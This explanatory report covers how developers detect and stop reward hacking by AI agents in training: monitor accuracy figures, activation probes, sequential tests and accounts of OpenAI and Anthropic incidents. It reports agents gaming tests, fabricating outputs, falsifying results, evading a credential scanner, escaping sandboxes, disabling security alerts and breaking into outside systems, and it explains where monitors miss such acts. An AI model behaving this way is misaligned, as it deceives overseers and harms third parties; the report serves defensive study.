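In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and prompted them to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task. After more than 40,000 attempts, they had 395 candidate tasks with at least one hack. They tested these in further rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and confirmed 331 environments as hackable.

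The dataset contains 3,632 exploit trajectories and 2,352 honest baselines, which are successful runs without the adversarial prompt. In 2,243 of the exploits, the agent wrote code that passed the tests but did none of the real work. In 1,071 it fabricated the expected output, and in 428 it replaced or altered system programs or standard libraries. Some exploits belong to more than one category.

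To test detection, Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each trajectory was, from 0 to 1. They prepared three versions of every exploit and compared their ratings with those of the honest baselines, using two measures. The first is the AUC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest rollout. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The second is the share of hacks the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of honest rollouts.

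| What the monitor read | AUC | Hacks caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Actions, with reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% |

When the monitor sees only actions and not the full reasoning, its AUC falls only a little, but the share of hacks it catches at a 5% false positive rate nearly halves. The two can differ this much because the AUC covers every threshold, including those that flag far more honest work than a developer could accept. Suppose 1,020 of the 51,000 rollouts in a run (2%) are hacks. At a 5% false positive rate, the monitor would catch about 840 of them with full reasoning and 450 with actions only. In both cases it would also flag about 2,500 honest rollouts, so most alerts would be false.

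The experiment's design limits how far these results apply to training. The prompt told the agents to hack, which probably made their reasoning more revealing than that of an agent that starts taking shortcuts without being told to. Commentary was removed only from the exploits and not from the honest baselines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading actions alone. The monitor also scored only complete trajectories, so its AUC of 0.97 does not show how well it could judge a rollout halfway through.

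*BenchShield* (2026) reports a far worse result from a small sample of trajectories on 26 tasks. The model received the task description, the trajectory and the outcome, but no record of how the agent's actions affected the grade. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Its accuracy was 36.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

One reason may be that the same action can be a successful hack under one grader and harmless under another. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found agents editing the test files, but the grader restores those files before running them, so the edits never worked. A monitor without this information cannot tell whether the edit earned the reward. During training, a developer may want to flag the attempt anyway, but BenchShield also checks whether it affected the reward.

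CAISI's reviewing models often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, but became significantly more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. Developers usually have a reference solution for each training task, so they could give it to their detectors too. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models and gives them examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) finds that more capable monitors are better at distinguishing reward hacking from honest failure.

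The text an agent writes can mislead even a good monitor. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a language model judged code from a small policy that could overwrite its own tests. The judge detected hacks slightly less often when the code had more comments or printed "All tests passed!". The correlations were weak, at −0.12 and −0.04, but they matter more once a monitor's verdict affects the reward and the policy can learn from it.

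Reading the record also takes a lot of compute. A monitor that rereads the full record after every turn of a 300-turn rollout processes about 150 times as much text as one that reads it once at the end, if the turns are equally long and the monitor saves nothing between readings. Developers can reduce the amount of reading by checking less often or by showing the monitor only the latest turns, but the monitor is then more likely to miss a hack spread over many turns.

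### Classifiers that read the policy's internal state

An activation classifier avoids most of this cost because it uses numbers that the policy has already computed. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be written as a vector *h*. The simplest classifier, a linear probe, turns this vector into a score:

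score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*. The product w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and adding *b* shifts that sum up or down to give *z*. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a *z* of −3 gives 0.05. The developer finds *w* and *b* by fitting the formula to labelled examples of hacking and honest work.

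This gives a score for each token, but the developer needs one for the whole rollout. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) applies the probe to a simplified representation of the activations. It averages the scores over all tokens in the reasoning or the answer, then over several layers, and flags the rollout if the result is at least 0.5. The F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across three small models trained on examples of hacking. The test treated a GPT-4o judge's labels as correct.

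Averaging the token scores works poorly when the hack is brief. Suppose eight tokens in a 600-token answer score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The mean is 0.061, barely above the 0.05 of a fully honest answer, and in a 60,000-token rollout it would be 0.0501. If the developer averages only the eight highest scores, the result is 0.9 in both cases. But a longer honest rollout is more likely to contain eight stray high scores, so the threshold has to suit the rollout's length. A third option is attention pooling, in which the classifier learns how much weight to give each token. Wong and colleagues combine it with an emphasis on the highest scores, and set their threshold so that the probe flags 5% of the honest examples in a separate dataset.

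*hacktrace* compares several detectors on the same coding attempts. The agent could edit the tests in some problems and only read them in others. The main activation classifier averages the eight highest token scores. AUC here measures how well a detector separates hacks from honest attempts at the same problem.

| Detector | Extra time | Extra tokens | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests |
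|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 features of the code's structure | 0.4 ms | 0 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 22 features, including values from the visible tests | 1.2 ms | 0 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Small language model with a prompt | 35.7 ms | 1,140 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Activation classifier | 3.2 ms | 0 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and 22 features combined | 8.4 ms | 0 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The simplest set of features works well when agents cheat by changing the tests but is no better than guessing when they can't. The activation classifier works well in both settings, with about a tenth of the language model's delay. The language model had only eight billion parameters, though, so its score of 0.672 is weak evidence of how well a frontier model would do.

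The examples used to fit a classifier also determine what it misses. On the problems with editable tests, when the hacktrace developers labelled only successful exploits as hacks, their detectors often ranked failed attempts to cheat below honest work. The AUC for recognising attempts was 0.133 to 0.650, and it rose to 0.946 to 0.998 when the developers labelled the attempts themselves as hacks.

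These were short exercises, with at most three turns of 600 tokens, and the prompt included an instruction to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". The results are stronger evidence that the signal exists than that it would persist over hundreds of turns of ordinary work. An activation classifier also does not explain its score, so a person or a language model still has to find out what the agent did. It also needs access to the policy's activations, which the developer training the model has but an outside evaluator usually does not.

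### Which detectors notice an unfair task

Language-model monitors are the most useful here because they can read an error message and assess whether the agent or the environment caused it. CAISI says its transcript reviews can reveal basic problems with tools and tasks as well as cheating. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 agent transcripts and reports tool faults among the quality issues it found. Both reviews took place after the evaluations, but the same kind of review could also be done during training.

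*IQuest-Q1* describes how a developer might use a diagnosis of why a rollout failed. If the policy caused the failure, the developer uses the rollout for training. If the environment caused it, they exclude the rollout, and if the grader was at fault, they put it on hold. A model may propose the cause, but its diagnosis counts only if the execution records support it. *IQuest-Q1* presents this as a design and does not measure how often the diagnoses are right.

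Rules can detect mechanical defects, such as a tool that returns the same error in most rollouts or a server that stops responding. They can also make a task unfair. If a network rule blocks a package that the honest solution needs, no honest agent can pass, so developers need to review blocked commands as well as suspected hacks. A planted weakness doesn't show whether the rest of the task is fair. The activation classifiers in these studies were trained to detect hacking, so they would miss a broken tool or an overly strict test unless the agent responded by cheating.

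| Detector | Input | Delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Commands, file paths, network traffic | Almost none; can block an action before it runs | Routes that nobody listed, and forbidden commands inside scripts |
| Planted weaknesses | Use of a decoy file or deliberate bug | Almost none if the log feeds a live alert; otherwise the end of the rollout | Every hack that does not use the planted weakness |
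| Language-model monitor | Task, actions, results and often reasoning | One model call per check, longer for long records | Hacks that resemble honest work, especially without the reasoning or details of the grader |
| Activation classifier | The policy's internal numbers for each token | Milliseconds | Hacks unlike its training examples, and defects in the task itself |

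## How early a hack can be recognised

How early a developer can recognise a hack depends on the hack as well as on the detector. An agent may do nothing suspicious until its hack is nearly complete, so even a classifier that returns a score within milliseconds can flag the hack too late.

### Lead time

In most hacks, the agent explores its surroundings, finds a weakness, uses it and then collects the reward. Suppose the cheating agent in the date library example works for 60 turns. It lists the version history at turn 12, opens the maintainers' fix at turn 15 and pastes it in at turn 20. It spends the remaining turns running tests and tidying the code, and then the grader gives it a reward of 1.

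Lead time is the time, or the number of steps, between the first alert and the moment the hack is complete. That moment depends on what the developer wants to prevent. If an agent sees a fix at turn 15 and collects the reward for pasting it at turn 60, an alert at turn 20 comes 40 turns early for keeping training from reinforcing the hack, but five turns late for keeping the agent from seeing the fix. Withholding the reward is usually enough for a pasted fix, but when an agent is about to break into someone else's computer, the developer has to stop the act itself.

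An alert also has to leave enough time to respond. The Li²SAO experiment allowed 300 turns and 3,600 seconds, so an agent that used up both limits would average 12 seconds per turn. An alert at turn 12 would then come three turns, or 36 seconds, before the agent opened the fix. Software can hold a command in that time, but a person would hardly have time to read the record and decide.

### Which hacks show early

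| Hack | When it becomes distinguishable from honest work |
|---|---|
| Opening a leaked answer | When the agent reads the file |
| Fetching the published fix | When the fix appears in a command's output |
| Editing the tests | When the agent saves the change |
| Replacing a system program that the tests rely on | When the agent overwrites the program |
| Hard-coding the expected outputs | Often only at submission |
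| Passing weak tests with code that does no real work | Usually only at submission |
| Using an answer remembered from training data | Sometimes only in the agent's reasoning |

A monitor can't tell whether a hard-coded output is a placeholder or a cheat until the agent submits its work, because honest programmers hard-code outputs too. An engineer may have a function return a fixed value, check that the rest of the program runs, and then write the real calculation.

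The hacks that become recognisable late may also be the common ones. Of the 3,632 exploits that Bercovich and colleagues collected, 62% passed the tests without any real logic, while 15% involved reading the grader's code or an answer key. The researchers prompted the agents to cheat, so the proportions may differ in ordinary training.

Better protection can further increase the share of hacks that can only be recognised late. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an agent model for office work, adds the grading files only after sealing off the agent's process, so the agent can't read or edit them during the rollout. This removes two of the hacks that are easiest to catch early, but an agent can still write empty code that happens to pass. *Occamy-1.0* therefore also audits complete trajectories. One of its warning signs is an unusually high reward for little work, which is visible only after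 the grader has finished.

### Why the early steps are ambiguous

A monitor gains little from seeing an action that honest agents also take often, even if nearly every hack begins with it. For example, an agent may read the tests to find out what the code should do, or because it plans to fool them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of rollouts are hacks, and that the agent reads the tests in 90% of hacks and 60% of honest rollouts. Seeing the agent read the tests then raises the probability of a hack from 2% to only 3%. If the agent edits the tests in 50% of hacks but only 0.5% of honest rollouts, seeing an edit raises the probability from 2% to 67%.

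Some of the missing evidence is available before the rollout starts. *BenchShield* identifies four sources for deciding whether a rollout is a hack: the transcript shows what the agent attempted, the grader's code shows which attempts could affect the grade, the task's configuration shows whether the opportunity existed, and the outcome record shows whether the attempt affected the reward. Only the outcome record is unavailable until the rollout is graded. A developer can give a live monitor the grader's code and the configuration from the first turn, and the transcript as it is produced.

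Even with that information, a monitor that judges actions one at a time can miss a hack spread over several actions that each look acceptable. OpenAI describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. When a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the first attempt, the model split the credential into pieces that the scanner did not recognise. The model openly described its purpose in its reasoning and in comments to the user, so a monitor that read those could have recognised the plan before the model completed it.

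Repeated failures can also be a warning sign. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model was supposed to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the public benchmark called for posting them on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this step. A monitor that detected the repeated attempts might have given most of an hour's warning, although an honest agent with a broken network connection also fails repeatedly.

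### Checking the same rollout many times

The obvious response is to check after every step, but this gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. If it has a 0.1% chance of flagging any one step of an honest rollout, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18%

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of honest steps, and its errors are independent, it would interrupt 26% of honest rollouts that reach the Li²SAO limit of 300 turns. In a run of 51,000 rollouts, each 200 steps long and 98% of them honest, it would interrupt about 9,000 honest attempts. To keep the false positive rate for a whole 200-step rollout at 1%, the developer would have to lower the rate per step to about 0.005%. The monitor would then need much stronger evidence before raising an alert, so it would catch hacks later and miss some of them.

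A false positive rate measured on complete rollouts does not apply to checks at every step. Flagging 5% of complete honest rollouts may be tolerable, but a monitor that independently flagged 5% of honest steps would interrupt almost every honest 200-step rollout.

Errors are rarely independent, though. If the monitor flags a harmless file name at turn 30, it may flag it again at turn 31. The share of honest rollouts with at least one false alarm can range from 0.1%, if the monitor makes all its errors on the same few rollouts, to 20%, if no rollout receives more than one. The developer can find the real figure only by running the monitor on complete honest rollouts and counting those with at least one alarm.

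One simple way to reduce false alarms is to have the monitor act only after it has flagged two steps. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, this reduces the chance of a false alarm over 200 steps from 18% to 1.7%. But the monitor would then miss any hack with only one conspicuous step, such as opening the published fix.

### Adding up evidence with a sequential test

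A more systematic method weighs each step's evidence and acts when the total is strong enough. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed it during the Second World War as the sequential probability ratio test. After each step, the monitor updates a ratio *L*, which starts at 1:

L_new = L_old × p(result if the rollout is a hack) / p(result if the rollout is honest)

The developer chooses an acceptable false positive rate α and an acceptable share of missed hacks β. These determine two thresholds:

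flag the rollout if L ≥ (1 − β) / α

clear the rollout if L ≤ β / (1 − α)

With α at 1% and β at 10%, the monitor flags a rollout when *L* reaches 90, clears it when *L* falls to about 0.10, and keeps checking while *L* is between those thresholds.

Suppose the monitor flags 10% of the steps in a hacked rollout and 1% of those in an honest one. Each flagged step multiplies *L* by 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.99 = 0.91. Two flagged steps in a row bring *L* to 100, so the monitor stops the rollout. If the two flags are ten steps apart, *L* reaches only about 42 and the monitor keeps checking. If the first 25 steps are all unflagged, it clears the rollout and stops checking.

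This last rule doesn't suit reward hacks. Wald's test assumes that a hacked rollout differs from an honest one from the first step, but an agent may work honestly for 150 turns and then come across the answer. The test would have cleared the rollout long before then. Removing the lower threshold doesn't solve the problem, because 150 unflagged steps reduce *L* to less than a millionth, and the monitor would then need nine flagged steps in a row to reach 90. A developer can instead prevent *L* from falling below 1, so that two flags close together raise an alert whenever they occur. But the monitor then has a new chance of a false alarm at every stage of the rollout, so Wald's formula no longer guarantees the 1% rate.

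The test also becomes far too confident if it treats correlated flags as independent evidence. A monitor that rereads the whole record each turn may flag turns 12, 13 and 14 because of the same command at turn 12. The test then multiplies *L* by 10 three times and reaches 1,000, although the single suspicious act justifies only one factor of 10.

The correct calculation of *L* uses the probability of the whole sequence of scores, including how each score depends on the earlier ones. If a developer knows those probabilities, *L* will ever exceed 1/α in at most a share α of honest rollouts, however long they run. For a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is 100. *E-valuator* (2025) applies this approach to agents. After each step, a separate model scores the trajectory, and a sequential test uses all the scores so far to decide whether the agent is heading for a wrong answer. The test allows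 for dependence between the scores and aims to keep false alarms below a rate the user sets.

*E-valuator* predicts whether the agent will succeed, not whether it is cheating. If a developer fitted it to grades from weak tests, successful hacks would count as correct and the monitor would not flag them. To adapt it to detect hacks, the developer would need complete rollouts labelled as honest or hacked. The probabilities would also change during training as the policy and its cheats changed, so the developer would have to keep collecting new examples.

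### How much an unfinished rollout reveals

The natural way to measure early detection is to cut recorded rollouts short and test how well a monitor recognises the hacks from what remains. *hacktrace* tests its detectors this way on short coding exercises. The activation scores are available before the agent finishes a turn and take about as much computing time as one extra token. But *hacktrace* describes its results on unfinished attempts as retrospective and says they do not establish that the detectors can recognise a hack before the agent acts.

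One reason for this caution is that the labels describe the agent's final code, not its earlier actions. If an attempt ends in a hack, every shortened version of it is labelled "hack", even if the agent had not yet begun to cheat. Some of those versions may already contain the cheating code, so recognising them is not early detection. Others may contain only honest work, and a monitor that gives them a low score hasn't made a mistake.

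The exercises were also very short. Bercovich and colleagues used much longer tasks, but their monitor scored only complete trajectories.

A more useful test would record the step at which the agent first uses the weakness. HackBench already labels the commands that carry out a hack, so its records could supply that step. The developer could then replay each rollout from the start, with the threshold set so that the monitor interrupts an acceptable share of complete honest rollouts. The results would show how many hacks the monitor flags before that step, and how far ahead. Unlike accuracy measured by the share of the trajectory seen, this measure can be applied to a live rollout, because it doesn't require knowing how long the rollout will be.

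An incident reported by Anthropic shows that the decisive moment can come late in a run. In a security exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to break into a fictional company's chat application. According to Anthropic, it attacked the intended target without success for about 1,800 actions, then found a real company with a nearly identical name at action 1,816. It began downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841 and deleted an account at around action 1,911. The record has about 2,074 actions, so the agent found the wrong target about 88% of the way through. An alert at that point would have come 25 actions before the download began and about 95 before the deletion.

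### Replaying monitors on known incidents

Anthropic ran several of its existing monitors over the records of three incidents, involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In each, the model believed or claimed that its actions were part of an exercise, and it attacked real systems through an internet connection that a configuration error had left open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

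Anthropic's cyber classifiers raised the earliest alerts. These classifiers normally stop customers from using Claude for attacks, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had acted, because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every record, many of them before the model reached the internet.

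The lead time appears very long because the classifiers were detecting the assigned work, not the hack. In a security exercise the agent is supposed to attack something, so the classifiers would stop honest attempts as well. Anthropic does not use them in these evaluations because they flag too much. The developer needs a monitor that can tell an attack on the permitted target from an attack on anyone else.

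The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode comes closer to this. It judges each action before it runs, and the agent can try something else after a denial. Three denials in a row trigger a question to the user. The table shows the share of recorded actions that the classifier would have denied. The last column gives the average number of actions before three consecutive denials, assuming denials occur independently at that rate.

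| Model | Actions denied | Average actions before three denials in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | 7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | 11 |
| Internal research model | 7% | About 3,100 |

Real denials probably cluster around the most dangerous actions, so the classifier might have alerted a person to the research model sooner than this calculation implies. Anthropic still concludes that auto mode would have missed most of that incident. It suggests that the model's work looked unusually like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier had instructions to permit. In limited follow-up tests, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a denial with a similar action, which the classifier also denied, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

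Anthropic also tested an offline monitor, which reads records without delaying the agent. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as a reason to allow the attack.

In the tests by Bercovich and colleagues, reasoning made hacks easier to detect, and the research model's incident suggests the same. The offline monitor flagged that incident only because the model detected the harm and wrote about it, not because of the commands or their results. It is therefore unsafe to rely on monitoring only with the reasoning or only without it. A developer could score each rollout both ways and treat a large difference between the scores as a warning, but this would roughly double the monitoring cost and might add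 false alarms.

Anthropic ran these tests itself on three incidents it already understood, and it gives no false positive rate for honest runs of a similar length. The tests therefore can't establish how well the monitors would perform on the next incident. An unfamiliar case can stay hidden for months. Anthropic's first scan for past cases, which covered about 141,000 records, missed a break-in from January 2026 because the search had not picked up some of the transcripts with internet access. The company identified the break-in only in August.

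OpenAI similarly tested a monitor that considers the whole trajectory, by replaying a small set of cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, but it gives no rates. The model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the replays, so some of the misbehaviour may not have recurred.

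### How long detection took in the Hugging Face incident

In the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer had to recognise a hack while it was in progress. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a security benchmark in which each task is to exploit a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI gives the following sequence of events in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Agents' behaviour | Detection and response |
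|---|---|---|
| 8–12 May | In training, an agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through a shared software server; another leaves a message there for other agents | None at the time |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | A team sees some of the messages and forbidden connections |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gain administrator rights on the server | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
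| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the server unavailable | Responders find the intrusion and rebuild the server; evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | None at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face discloses the break-in; OpenAI contacts it as a customer |
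| 19–20 July | Agents gain further access to OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raises an alert; OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in the next day |

The agents first reached the internet from the rebuilt server just after midnight UTC on 8 July. About 76 hours later, they first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came eleven and a half days after the first connection and more than eight days after the break-in began. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, ended it and told the public.

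The monitoring tool's alert of 27 June, however, came two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the server as a message board, but they didn't recognise how serious the behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

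OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has published a test of this claim. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, covers how the agents behaved but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The report makes the claim more plausible, because the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But the Mythos 5 replay shows that a monitor can fail even with access to the reasoning.

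The actions alone were a less reliable record. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts it examined had falsified the results of some of their own commands. The cases it noticed were all small, easily spotted experiments, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing them. But falsifying results could disguise what an agent did afterwards, and METR can't rule out that it missed subtler cases.

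OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the secret that each task asked for. Greenblatt's summary of the joint investigation for Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says they developed this universal cheat within four hours. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a secret obtained the wrong way, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented this check and that the cheat would have worked.

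An AI system classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It judged that about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate. The distinction still matters for early detection, because a monitor that looked only for stolen answers could have missed the days of research into the scorer before the break-in.

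Once some agents had found a way in, others needed much less time. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it. A monitor that watches each agent separately may therefore have days to recognise the first agent but very little time to recognise those that follow.

The earliest warning sign was that no model had ever solved some of the tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. METR attributes the search for cheats largely to impossible tasks and cites the ExploitGym team's estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. A developer could have monitored the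 agents on the 198 unsolved tasks more closely from their first action. This is harder with a new task, which has no history of failed attempts.

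## From an alert to a stopped rollout

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. A better detector would not have changed that decision. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which alerts stop a rollout, who or what stops it, and how quickly.

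### The path of an alert

In a typical design, the sandbox sends out a record of each event as it happens, such as a command, a file change or a network connection. Each record includes the time, the task, the rollout and the policy version. A detector that needs little compute, such as a set of rules or an activation classifier, checks every event and passes suspicious cases to a language-model monitor, which needs more compute but can take context into account. A controller then acts on the verdict. It is an ordinary program with permission to hold a command, freeze a sandbox or end a rollout. A person reviews serious or unclear cases.

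In the date library example, the agent runs `git log --all` at turn 12 and a rule flags the command. A language model then reads the task and the last few turns. If the agent seems to be checking when the bug first appeared, the controller logs the alert and lets the command run. If the agent has just written that the maintainers must have published a fix by now, the controller can refuse the command.

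The agent must not be able to switch any of this off, even by mistake. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this instruction to monitoring notifications as well and disabled security alerts.

The controller also needs a rule for when a monitor fails to return a score. It can let the action run, which leaves agents unwatched just when the system is overloaded, or hold it, which may leave hundreds of sandboxes idle. Gaps in coverage can last for months. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. They found that about 10% of the internal coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have escaped review between May and July.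 OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they found. A developer can look for such gaps by comparing the number of actions the sandboxes ran with the number the monitor scored.

### Blocking and non-blocking checks

A blocking monitor checks each action before letting it run, while a non-blocking monitor checks actions as the agent carries on. We can compare them on a rollout at the Li²SAO limits, with 300 turns of 12 seconds each, assuming a blocking check takes two seconds.

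| | Hold every action | Hold only ten risky actions | Check while the agent continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per rollout | 10 minutes | 20 seconds | None |
| Monitoring capacity | Enough for peak demand | Enough for the risky actions at peak demand | Checks can wait in a queue |
| What can happen before a verdict | Nothing | Any action outside the risky group | About 75 actions if the verdict takes 15 minutes, 150 if it takes 30 |

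With 256 sandboxes open and every action held, about 37 sandboxes would be waiting for a verdict at any moment. The delay can also make a task unfair. If the time limit keeps running during the checks, an honest agent loses ten minutes of its hour, enough time for about 50 turns. The developer can avoid this by stopping the clock during each check.

Holding only some actions causes far less delay than holding every action, and the developer can choose which to hold based on whether their effects can be undone. The developer can undo a change to a file inside the sandbox by deleting the sandbox, but can't take back a message sent to an outside server. So it makes sense to hold network connections, uses of credentials and commands that reach beyond the task's own files, and to check other actions without blocking them.

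A non-blocking monitor can prevent more harm when the agent takes longer to get from the first sign to the damage. Claude Opus 4.7 began its download 25 actions after it found the wrong company. If that run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, like the others Anthropic studied, those actions would have taken between 7 and 25 minutes at an average pace. A monitor that took half an hour to raise an alert would have missed the start of the download, but it might still have stopped the agent from deleting an account 70 actions later.

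OpenAI points out that blocking safeguards also limit what a developer can learn about how a model would act without them. If nothing outside the sandbox is at risk, a developer may prefer to let the agent finish and withhold its reward until a monitor has read the whole trajectory. This can keep the policy from learning the hack, and it leaves a complete record of what the agent did.

### OpenAI's layered system

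During 2026, OpenAI moved from reviewing its agents' work afterwards to interrupting it. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in March, a language model read the company's coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. By July, OpenAI's whole-trajectory monitor for its long-running model could pause a session and alert the user, who could examine the record and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

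OpenAI rated the unwanted actions that slipped through in its replay test as low severity, but its examples seem more serious than that. In one, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, the model logged into its user's other machines without a good reason and tried to reach machines belonging to other employees. These actions caused little damage, but a developer who wants to prevent harm should rate an action by the damage it could have caused.

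The first version of the July safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt less. They also rely on a user who knows what the model is supposed to be doing. A training run has thousands of rollouts and no such user, so staff or software must decide whether a paused rollout may continue.

In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a system for monitoring models during training and evaluation. Activation classifiers run on every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation at each stage. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging such activity. If the activity probably crosses a critical security boundary, the system pages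 the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This reverses the default that applied in June, but it still depends on people doing what the company expects. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's August announcement leaves pausing to the teams.

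The August targets allow up to an hour between the first sign and a pause, which is as long as an entire rollout under the Li²SAO limits. By then, a coding rollout would have ended and its reward might already have gone into an update. The targets are better suited to incidents like the one in July, when many agents worked on the same attack for days.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) divides the monitoring into four layers, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes in detail.

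| Layer | What runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation classifiers | Flag as much as possible and accept some false alarms |
| 1 | A language model | Reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | Investigating agents | Reconstruct the events, and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence |
| 3 | Further automated investigation | For sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs, system records and earlier incidents before alerting a person |

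The most advanced reinforcement learning runs no longer use the activation classifiers described in August, a change NDTV Profit attributes to the classifiers' sensitivity. A language model reviews these runs at the end of every turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, so a turn can evidently last a long time.

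Urgent alerts now typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first flag. Some critical alerts pause the affected work automatically, but otherwise training continues during investigations. Outside this frontier training, the system pages people only during working hours, according to Diario TI.

When OpenAI replayed the agents' behaviour from July, the October system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident began in security evaluations where its monitors for misbehaviour were not running, so turning on the existing monitors might have helped as much as improving them.

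The other case is stronger evidence because the alert came during a training run. In September, a model in training used DNS queries, which computers send to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The team could investigate while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. One detection isn't enough to estimate how often the system catches such behavior, and the alert came after the model had reached the internet.

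### Anthropic's blocking classifier

Anthropic chose to block. Before its July incidents, it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Diario TI reports that Anthropic sampled 0.2% of some of its traffic and that the incidents occurred in that traffic. At that rate, any one incident had a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled.

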